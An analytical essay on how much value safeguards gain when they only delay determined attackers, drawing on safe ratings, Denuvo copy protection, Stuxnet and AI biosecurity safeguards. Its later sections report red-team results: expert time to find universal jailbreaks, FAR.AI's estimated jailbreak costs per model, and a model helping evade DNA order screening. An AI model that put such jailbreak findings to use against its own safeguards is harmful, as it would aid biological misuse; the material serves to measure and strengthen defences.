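# The value of safeguards that only delay determined adversaries

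## What a delaying safeguard is and how to reckon its worth

A delaying safeguard is a barrier that its designers expect a determined adversary to get past eventually. A determined adversary here means an attacker who keeps trying after the first failures and has skill, money and time to devote to the attack. A burglary-resistant safe, for example, is certified to withstand attack for a stated number of minutes, and its makers do not promise that it will keep out a skilled burglar with good tools and several days to work.

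People who favor protections around advanced AI systems often grant that these measures will fail against someone with enough skill and patience, but argue that they buy time. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests and answers they judge harmful. Outsiders keep finding jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what these safeguards should block. Companies also guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without supervision. Governments restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips. The value of the time gained depends on how much of it there is and what people do with it.

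### Safes, alarms and guards

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organization, rates safes by having technicians attack them. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), commonly called UL 687, names each class after the attack used to test it. A TL-15 safe has to withstand 15 minutes of attack with tools on its door and front face. A TRTL-30 safe has to withstand 30 minutes of attack with tools and cutting torches. The highest class, TXTL-60X6, has to withstand an hour of attack with tools, torches and explosives, on the body as well as the door. Only the time when a tool is on the safe counts, so a 15-minute test can take hours. UL tests gun safes and similar household containers less severely. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* lists three levels: five minutes by one technician with common hand tools, ten minutes by two technicians with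 more aggressive tools, and ten minutes with the most advanced tools, where a smaller hole is enough to fail.

*Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains why these low numbers are less alarming than they seem. Testers work in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market, so a container that the US government rates at zero minutes against forced attack may still take a burglar an hour or longer to open in the field, where the work draws attention. A rating is also not a guaranteed minimum, because somebody may invent a better tool after the test. Blaze therefore treated the ratings as guidelines for comparing safes. An attacker can eventually open any safe, so the useful differences are how long that takes, what resources it requires and what evidence it leaves.

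A fifteen-minute delay can be enough if someone is on the way to respond. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed this as P > D + R, meaning that protection time must exceed detection time plus reaction time. Protection time is a barrier's hold time, or how long it resists a given adversary. In Schwartau's example of a jewelry store, the window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm registers the break-in within a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive. That leaves the store exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner has to consider how much the robbers can take in that time.

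Sandia National Laboratories' *Physical Protection 101* (2008), a training course for bioscience laboratories, adds two refinements. First, the calculation must include the time it takes to check that an alarm is real, because guards don't set out until someone has done so. Second, only the delay that comes after detection counts. If a vault door resists for 30 minutes but the sensor doesn't pick up the intruder until minute 25, the guards have only five minutes. The course therefore advises better detection early in the intruder's path and more delay late in it.

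American drug regulations combine delay with detection. *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* (2002), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a safe for the most tightly controlled drugs to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 30. A man-minute is one person's work for one minute. Where the quantity and type of drug call for it, the safe must also have an alarm that signals directly to a security firm, the police or a 24-hour control station. Ten minutes' delay would provide little protection if nobody were alerted to the break-in.

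Computer security had nothing like these measurements when Blaze wrote, but AI testers have begun to produce some. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a 40-fold difference between two models, released six months apart, in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute's testers also found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. This effort does not translate directly into hold time, because a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find may take the next person minutes if the expert publishes it. A burglar who has opened one safe must start again on the next. Blaze observed that inexpensive, low-risk attacks with easily replicated benefits are common in computing but rare in physical security.

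### How delay pays

When an alarm can summon a guard, a delay of minutes may be enough to stop the attack altogether. If nobody can respond, the delay has to be useful in some other way.

A delay may spare people harm while it lasts. If a barrier keeps criminals from a tool until June, the harm they would have done with it before June does not happen. This benefit does not require anyone else to act. It stops growing when the barrier falls, and it is real only if the criminals do not do the same damage later.

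Defenders can also use the time to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the window for doing so the adaptation buffer. It runs from when defenders know of or foresee a capability to when malicious actors can use it. Toner suggests that defenders could use it to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their cybersecurity, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, and would build policy against AI misuse around such work. A delaying safeguard lengthens the buffer by pushing back the date when a capability becomes widely available. Forecasting the capability sooner also lengthens it. A company that tests whether its models help novices with biological weapons, and publishes a clear warning, can add months to the buffer without blocking anyone.

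Some things lose their value with age. An examination paper is worth stealing only until the morning of the exam, so its lock needs to last only until then. The stolen weights of a leading AI model also lose value as newer models overtake it, although the model can still do everything it could on the day of the theft. How much this loss of value helps depends on what the thief wanted. After a year or two, the weights have lost most of their value to a thief who hoped to compete with the best models, but they may be just as useful to one who wanted help with a particular crime.

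Some attackers also give up. From January 1999, the Dutch building code required burglary-proof doors and windows in new homes. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, compared burglary in homes from before and after the change, using a national crime survey with 9,784 respondents in homes dating from 1993 or later. They estimated that the rule cut the annual burglary rate in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%, a fall of 26%. They found no evidence that burglars had moved on to older houses, bicycle theft or car break-ins.

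Burglars apparently tried the newer homes about as often as the older ones but left empty-handed more often. Over two years, they broke into or tried to break into 4.32% of the older homes in the sample and 4.12% of the newer ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalog of program evaluations, also lists no significant change in attempted burglary from the study. The locks only had to hold until a burglar lost patience or nerve. How well the result carries over to AI depends on who is attacking. It gives some reason to hope that delay will stop curious or impatient people, who probably make up most of those who try to misuse a chatbot, but little reason to expect it to stop a determined adversary, who by definition does not leave after the first failure.

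### Barriers in a row and ways around them

Hold time describes a single barrier. What the barrier achieves depends on the time gained, which is how much later an adversary gets a capability because of the barrier, taking every other route into account. A barrier with a hold time of ten years gains no time if the adversary can bypass it on the first day.

When an intruder must pass several barriers in turn, their delays add up. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* calculates the delay at a site by summing the time it takes to get through each barrier and the time spent moving between them, starting from the first detection. In its example, guards have about two minutes from the fence alarm to stop an intruder before he enters the building, and about six to stop him before he reaches the material inside. Sandia's course lists another benefit of layers, which is that each one adds a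 step at which an adversary may fail or abort.

The delays from two barriers add up only if an attacker has to do separate work for each, one after the other. An attacker who can prepare for the inner barrier while still working on the outer one needs little more than the longer of the two times. If the same trick defeats both, the inner barrier adds no delay.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) represents an attack as a tree, with the goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. The costs of steps that must all be completed are added together, but when the attacker can choose between methods, only the cheapest counts. Schneier's example is a safe, with invented prices. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such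 attack is to use threats, which costs $60,000. Making bribery $60,000 more expensive therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only $40,000.

Time works in the same way. Count in months from the date when the adversary would have had the capability with no barrier at all. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the hold times of the barriers along the guarded route, and let r be the month when the easiest remaining route opens, that is, the quickest other way to the same capability. Then:

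time gained = min(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, r)

Two barriers that must be broken one after the other, the first taking three months and the second five, hold for eight months in total. If another route around them opens at month 6, they delay the adversary by only six months. Strengthening them to hold for eight years would not increase that delay, so the money would be better spent on blocking the other route, if that is possible.

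Physical security engineers face the same problem when a barrier has a weak link. Sandia's course gives the example of a window in a concrete wall. Blaze found that many safes that would take serious effort to force have locks that someone with the right training can open without leaving evidence. For safeguards on AI models, the easiest remaining route is often an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Citing outside data, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between such models and the best proprietary ones at four to eight months in late 2025. However well a company builds its safeguards on its newest model, they can delay misuse by only about that long, unless the open model lacks the dangerous ability in question.

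### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

When another route opens depends a good deal on what the safeguard is meant to withhold. Toner distinguishes a fixed-capability target, which means keeping one particular level of ability out of reach, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, from a frontier target, which covers only the most advanced systems at any moment.

The difference matters because training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching a level of performance that some model has already reached quickly gets cheaper. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. To show what this would mean for controls, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, which has not happened with real nuclear weapons. Inspectors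 would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and their controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

When adversaries seek a fixed capability, the delay a barrier can still provide shrinks from the first day, even if nobody attacks it, because the easiest remaining route to that capability keeps getting easier. The barrier can at most delay adversaries until that route becomes feasible.

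A frontier target has no such end date, because what needs protecting changes as the frontier advances. A measure that delays a rival by six months on every new generation of models can keep that rival six months behind for as long as the measure works. The same measure may therefore achieve one aim but not the other. Toner gives the example of chip export controls, which are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

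### A worked example

Suppose a barrier that keeps a harmful AI capability from criminals would hold for eight months, but a comparable open-weight model comes out at month 6. The barrier then gains six months. Running it imposes a burden of 3 units a month, counting money, staff time and inconvenience to honest users. The company drops it at month 6, when it no longer serves a purpose, so the total burden is 18 units. Harm is measured in the same units. The value of those six months depends on the defenders.

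Suppose they start preparing at month 0. Without the barrier, harm would begin at 10 units a month and fall steadily by 1 unit a month as their work took effect, reaching zero at month 10. Total harm would be the area of a triangle, ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 units. With the barrier, the criminals get the capability at month 6, when harm has already fallen to 4 units a month, so total harm is ½ × 4 × 4 = 8 units. The barrier prevents 42 units of harm and imposes a burden of 18, for a net gain of 24.

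If nobody ever prepares, harm stays at 10 units a month for the 60 months counted. The barrier prevents the harm in the first six months, so the total falls from 600 units to 540. Subtracting the barrier's cost of 18 units leaves a gain of 42.

In the last version the defenders do prepare, and just as fast, but they start only when attacks begin, which is month 0 without the barrier and month 6 with it. Harm falls from 10 to zero in the same way in both cases and adds up to the same 50 units, but with the barrier it comes six months later. The barrier costs 18 and prevents none of the harm.

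| When defenders prepare | Harm without barrier | Harm with barrier | Share of harm avoided | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From month 0 | 50 | 8 | 84% | 18 | +24 |
| Never (over 60 months) | 600 | 540 | 10% | 18 | +42 |
| Only once attacks begin | 50 | 50 | 0% | 18 | −18 |

All three rows have the same barrier, the same price and the same six-month delay. But the delay removes most of the harm in one row, a tenth of it in another and none in the third.

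The net gain is largest where nobody prepares because there is more harm to avoid in that case, but 540 units of harm, nine-tenths of the total, still occur. A company that reported only the net figure could call this barrier a success without revealing how much harm remained. The gain also depends on counting harm only up to month 60. If the harm instead lasted for 60 months from whenever it began, the barrier would delay it without reducing it, and the 18 units would be lost here too.

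When to drop the barrier is a separate calculation. If defenders are at work from month 0, each month of delay is worth less than the last because it holds off less harm. At month 7 that harm falls to 3 units a month, which is what the barrier costs. The company would do best to drop the barrier then, a month before it was due to fail, even if no open model ever appeared.

A barrier is worth less when defenders foresee the capability. Had they begun work four months early, harm without the barrier would have started at 6 units a month and totaled 18. With the barrier, there would have been no harm, because the defenders would have finished their ten months of work on the day the criminals gained access. The barrier would therefore have prevented 18 units of harm and cost 18. Forecasting and delay both lengthen the adaptation buffer, so a defender with plenty of one needs less of the other.

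In this example, defenders who would otherwise wait for the first attack need to use only two months of the six-month delay to offset the burden of the barrier. If they start two months before the criminals get access, harm begins at 8 units a month and totals 32. That is 18 units less than if they had waited, which equals the barrier's burden.

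## Game copy protection and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

Outside AI, an economist has estimated how much money it is worth to computer game publishers when copy protection delays cracking by a few weeks. A computer worm's effect on Iran's uranium enrichment is much harder to measure, and nuclear analysts disagree about whether it caused a delay of years, months or none at all.

### Twelve weeks of copy protection

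Denuvo is software that publishers build into PC games to stop people from running pirated copies. Crackers, the hackers who specialize in removing such protection, usually get past it eventually, and then anyone can download the game for free. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what publishers gain before that happens. The study covered 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, an online store for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to *Games*, an article on the German technology site heise.

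If crackers went for the most popular games first, those games might outsell the others in spite of the piracy, and a simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead. Volckmann checked for this and found that price, popularity, genre and user ratings did not predict how soon crackers would break a game. Among games that interested cracking groups at all, TechSpot reports, the timing looked random. Some games lost their protection within days and others kept it for months, much as if an experimenter had assigned them at random, so Volckmann could attribute differences in revenue to the cracks.

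A crack in the first week after release cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. A game that held out for 12 weeks lost almost nothing. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes Volckmann's overall estimate, which is that Denuvo protected a mean of 15% and a median of 20% of total revenue. (heise applies the same two percentages to what cracked games lose in their first twelve weeks, which is a slightly different quantity.)

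The later a game is cracked, the less revenue it loses, because a crack can only take future sales and most sales of a new game come early. Suppose a crack takes a fifth of whatever a game has still to earn. If a crack after six weeks costs 5% of total revenue, the game had already earned three-quarters of its revenue by then. On those figures, the first six weeks of protection save 15% of revenue, or about 2.5% a week. The next six save 5%, or less than 1% a week, and further weeks save practically nothing.

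Pirates lose very little by waiting. If a game's copy protection fails in week 13, they get the same game they would have got on the first day. But by then, most of the people who were willing to pay have paid, so the publisher no longer has much reason to protect the game.

Large publishers seem to plan for this. TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix use Denuvo when a game comes out and remove it months later. Square Enix often removes it after about half a year to save on license fees, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). Based on Volckmann's figures, it could stop paying sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes his conclusion that there is "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months. He added that publishers might win some customers by removing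 it, because many players dislike it.

Those players complain that Denuvo makes games run worse. Volckmann mentions "negative technical side effects", and HotHardware describes buyers who feel they get a worse product than pirates do. The 15% measures only the extra revenue publishers receive, before license fees, and excludes any harm to the people who paid for the game.

Volckmann also had to infer sales from Steam reviews and player counts, so his estimate would be biased if a crack changed how many buyers left a review or kept playing. His check for predictable cracks could not cover traits that nobody recorded, such as how carefully a publisher had fitted the protection. But the pattern he found is what one would expect if most sales come early, which makes the decline over twelve weeks easier to trust than the exact percentages.

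The sample ends in 2022, and Denuvo has since become weaker. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that early in 2026, a new kind of bypass let pirates play protected games on the day of release. It required them to switch off some Windows security features, so more cautious pirates waited for a traditional crack. The same game could therefore have a hold time of zero against one pirate and several weeks against another. InternetUA reports that an anonymous cracker called voices38 broke a LEGO Batman game almost as soon as it came out, but needed about a month for Capcom's *Pragmata*. A month's delay would still have saved Capcom a good part of the loss.

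Denuvo sued voices38 in a US federal court in September 2026, listing 26 games. The cracker wrote on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal," according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). But a group known for the newer bypasses shut down that month after a member raised the risk of legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). The lawsuit may have done more to deter that group than the software had, but voices38 is a determined adversary.

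### What Stuxnet broke

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged industrial machinery. Many people believe the United States and Israel built it. Its target appears to have been the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. The worm was designed to change the motors' speed while hiding the change from the plant's operators. It had the same purpose as a delaying safeguard, since Iran could replace broken centrifuges and its opponents could expect to gain only time by breaking them.

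Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Kaspersky Lab, a computer security company, suggested that the worm might have set Iran back by "five years or more", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. *The New York Times* reported in January 2011 that it had delayed Iran's nuclear efforts, according to World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, quoted by the Cato Institute, concluded that it produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the attack may have left Iran better off.

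These analysts had much of the same evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Natanz, published regular counts of the centrifuges there and of the uranium they produced. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used these counts in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* to work out that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when the plant had at most 8,692. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, or about 870 machines. Iran therefore lost slightly more centrifuges in a few months than it might have lost in a bad year without sabotage.

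Iran's production of low-enriched uranium, the kind used as reactor fuel, still rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the damage was at its worst, and stayed at the higher level for months. By February 2011, Iran was producing it 60% faster than in 2009, according to *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011). The sabotage was therefore a serious setback when measured by broken centrifuges, but not when measured by uranium production.

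The plant could lose so many machines without losing output because many of them were not enriching anything. The worst damage was in a section with 18 groups of centrifuges, called cascades, each containing 164 machines. In November 2009, six of these cascades were enriching uranium and the other 12 were on standby without any. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades and six were still enriching, so it seems to have lost mostly machines it was not using. The worm may have been why they were idle, since 12 of the section's cascades had been enriching in June 2009. But Iran still had spare capacity a year after the disconnections, when Jones counted 53 cascades installed across the plant and only 31 in use.

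The Institute for Science and International Security, which published the analysis by Albright and colleagues, concluded in February 2011 that the worm slowed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The breakages also used up some of Iran's limited supply of replacement centrifuges. In this view, Stuxnet delayed Iran's ability to enrich uranium faster.

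The worm could have delayed Iran even though output rose, because delay is measured against what Iran would have produced without the worm. Barzashka saw no setback in the data but accepted this point, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes her as writing, "Perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate." Albright and colleagues noted that the plant was producing far less than its centrifuges were designed to. A year later, *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that average output had increased again, to about 150 kilograms a month, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to achieve it.

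The plant therefore fell well short of its design but did better than it had in 2009. The shortfall against the design probably overstates the effect of the sabotage, because some of it would have occurred anyway. In mid-2008, before the worm is thought to have reached Iran, an official from a government that followed the program closely said that the centrifuges were already breaking unusually often and that Iran was therefore running them below their intended speed.

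The worm may not have caused the breakages. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) notes that nobody outside the plant knows how many of its controllers the worm infected, and that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. Albright and colleagues considered badly made parts as a possible cause, but could not explain why these would have taken so long to fail. Iranian officials had an interest in playing down the damage, and their accounts differed. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges, while Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

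A delay of several years is hard to reconcile with these figures. Jones calculated that by early 2011 Iran had enough low-enriched uranium to produce the material for a bomb in a little over two months. A delay of some months in expanding the plant is plausible, but any delay in building up the stockpile, which mattered most for how soon Iran could build a weapon, was too small to see. Iran stopped enrichment at Natanz for a time in November 2010 without explaining why, and some analysts suspected the worm. Yet it reported making 471 kilograms of low-enriched uranium between mid-October and early February, according to BASIC's *Latest IAEA assessment of Iran’s nuclear program echoes recent Agency reports*, on top of the 3,135 it had produced since 2007.

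### What happened in the meantime

The obvious use for the time Stuxnet gained was diplomacy. Talks with Iran in Geneva in December 2010 and in Istanbul the following month failed. Iran did not agree to temporarily freeze parts of its program until November 2013, almost four years after the centrifuges broke. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. If Stuxnet had put Iran a year behind and Iran had never caught up, the negotiators would have faced a somewhat smaller program in 2013. Crediting Stuxnet with the agreement would also require showing that agreement would have been impossible if the program had been a year further along.

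The case that sabotage gained useful time is stronger for an earlier attack, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. According to a chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment, the attack set back Saddam Hussein's plans for a nuclear weapon but did not end his ambitions. He rebuilt the program in secret, and it moved slowly. When a US-led coalition drove his forces out of Kuwait in 1991, he still had no nuclear weapon to deter it. The delay was long enough to matter in that war, which nobody could have planned for in 1981.

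Barzashka also argued that Stuxnet helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its facilities that might have stayed hidden. She said Iran became more careful about protecting those facilities, which would make another cyberattack harder. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports her finding that the number of centrifuges had grown since August 2010, after the worm came to light.

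The argument about security is more convincing than the one about expansion. An operator who finds sabotage in a plant has a reason to guard it better. But Iran was already expanding. It had been installing centrifuges steadily until November 2009, and that September it had admitted to building a second, secret plant near Qom. In February 2010, months before the worm became public, it began enriching uranium to almost 20%, a step closer to weapons material. The attack may have strengthened Iran's resolve, but these decisions are not evidence that it did.

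If a barrier spurs an adversary on, the simple formula for time gained no longer works, because it treats the date when the easiest remaining route opens as fixed. An adversary who responds by spending more on another route brings that date forward, possibly to before it would have had the capability without the barrier. In that case the barrier has lost the defenders time, which could also happen with controls on advanced chips.

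Defenders can also lose time through overconfidence. Barzashka wrote that the world believed Iran had suffered a major setback, "leaving Iran to progress quietly". Governments that thought they had five years could reasonably have put off decisions they would have hurried had they known they had a few months. The worm also spread well beyond Iran, and Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries might adapt its code to attack power grids or other infrastructure in the United States.

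### Carrying the results over to other barriers

Volckmann's result applies to a barrier only if what it protects loses most of its value to its owner before the barrier fails. One test is whether the owner would mind if the adversary got it a year late. A game publisher would hardly mind, but someone guarding instructions for a weapon would mind nearly as much as if the adversary had got them on the first day, unless defenders had used the year to prepare.

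The games in the study also had the advantage that crackers had to break them one at a time, so each new game had a protected launch even after older ones had been cracked. A technique that opens every new product on the day it appears removes that advantage, as publishers found in 2026. Once attackers have such a technique, the number of weeks that past barriers held is a poor guide to how long the next one will hold.

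Sabotage like Stuxnet gains time only if it damages something the adversary is short of. Destroying idle centrifuges does little to slow a plant that has more than it can use. The people who order the sabotage also need a way to tell how much time they have gained, and work under way that they can finish in that time. The IAEA reported figures for Natanz every few months, but analysts still could not agree on whether Stuxnet had caused a delay of years or no delay at all.

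## Safeguards against biological misuse of AI models

AI companies have stronger safeguards against helping with biological weapons than against most other kinds of misuse. A model that can guide a student through laboratory work can also help someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet.

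### The layers

The first two layers are refusal training and classifiers. The classifiers check an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable model then answers the blocked request.

Companies also search past conversations for signs of misuse and can ban the people responsible, so a safeguard that holds for a few hours may be enough if they notice the attack within the first hour. In 2025, Anthropic said that it paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. It said it had also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details, and had prepared several ways to respond quickly to any it found.

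A classifier can block misuse only in the conversations it screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed these classifiers, until April 2026. During those eleven months, an ill-intentioned contractor would not have needed to defeat the classifiers. Anthropic also deliberately exempts some users, after checking by hand that their organizations are legitimate and keep information secure.

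### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by timing how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system. The newer system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. Both attacks worked, and they were about equally good at getting answers to requests for help with biological misuse.

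These times are for experts. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but gives no estimate. It also warns that a model's compliance does not show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. The institute found that jailbreaks extract information with accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards, so they seem to reduce accuracy little, and the quality of the help depends mainly on how good the model is.

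The times also don't measure detection. A company has far more opportunity to notice someone who spends seven hours trying to get forbidden answers than someone who succeeds in ten minutes. If monitoring works, the newer system may be better protected than the difference in effort suggests.

Results from two systems do not establish a trend, and the institute found uneven progress. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and even a well-defended system was often much easier to break on requests outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how often attacks succeeded, and the effort that companies put into their defenses mattered much more.

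### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, estimated what it costs to jailbreak different models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and generated 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. In July 2026, the team tried these combinations on four companies' leading models, using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

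To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24 more, and used the full set only for those that passed both rounds. An answer counted as a success if automated graders judged that it was helpful to the attacker, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details they sought. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

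| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random, any domain | Estimated cost in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

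The low prices are for the first jailbreak found in any domain. The technical report does not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Ten of the expert's combinations worked in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5.

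The biology result is less reassuring than it appears, because the automated graders missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. If they missed a third of the successes for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, since ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 met the threshold with the same graders. Even so, the graders may have missed others that should have met it.

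The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If three in every thousand combinations worked, a search of 1,000 would still find none about one time in twenty. Timm and colleagues could therefore be 95% confident only that working combinations are rarer than that, and that finding one at random would cost more than $14,000. An attacker with a better method than random search might pay less. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, although it considers them particularly effective against the best-defended models. The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and count only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time or the loss of any accounts the company closes. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct.

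A different kind of test that month gave worse results. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. This does not contradict FAR.AI's results, because a model can be made to reveal some information without having a universal jailbreak. But it is a reason not to take FAR.AI's zeros as proof that a model keeps biological information safe.

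The most recent results concern OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models will help someone get past the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The model refused every request with its full safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the biology classifiers, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the second layer of protection, the model's own refusals. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated versions a week later, including one that refused every request even without classifiers. These refusal rates do not measure how long it would take to jailbreak the classifiers.

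SecureBio also tested a version of the model without biological safeguards, which scored 69.8% on evading commercial DNA screening. Toner named such screening as something defenders could improve during an adaptation buffer. If models can already help people evade it, defenders have less protection when a jailbreak succeeds and more work to do before that happens.

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. In chemistry, FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs about $102, so the much stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 barely delay an attacker on any chemical task that Grok can do equally well. In biology, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities found nowhere else. Its safeguards can delay access to those capabilities until they appear in a less protected model or in an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can cheaply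 remove.

### What the classifiers cost

Classifiers block some legitimate requests and make a model more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system at Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. The system increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

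A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or about 500 refusals per million queries, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million under the earlier system. To save computing, the new system checks all traffic with a classifier that needs very little, because it reuses calculations the model has already made, and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more. The system needed 3.5% of the computing its predecessor used. If that predecessor added about as much to the computing needed to run a model as the 2025 system did, the new one adds less than 1%.

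The savings do not seem to have reduced security, although the two papers are hard to compare. For the first paper, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. But that version refused many more harmless queries than the later one with the 0.38-point increase, which Anthropic tested with automated attacks instead. The later version blocked over 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. For the second paper, Anthropic had people attack the same system that achieved the savings. In 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

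The safeguards restrict biologists more than other users, so an average over all users understates the effect on biologists. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August 2026, an update cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Fable 5 still diverts work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so researchers cannot use it for professional biology or drug development.

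The safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models slow down some defenders as well as attackers. The researchers affected include people who might develop vaccines and treatments, which are among the best uses of any time the safeguards gain. Anthropic gives life scientists it has vetted looser safeguards on some of its other models. It has promised a similar route to its most capable ones but has not yet opened it.

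### From hours of effort to days of delay

How long a safeguard delays an attack depends on how many people are attempting it, how skilled they are and whether they share their findings. Testers of Anthropic's 2026 system spent 1,736 hours in total to find one serious vulnerability, and the person who found it needed 30 hours. If 1,736 hours is the average effort required, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 43 weeks, but 43 people working separately could expect one of them to succeed in about a week.

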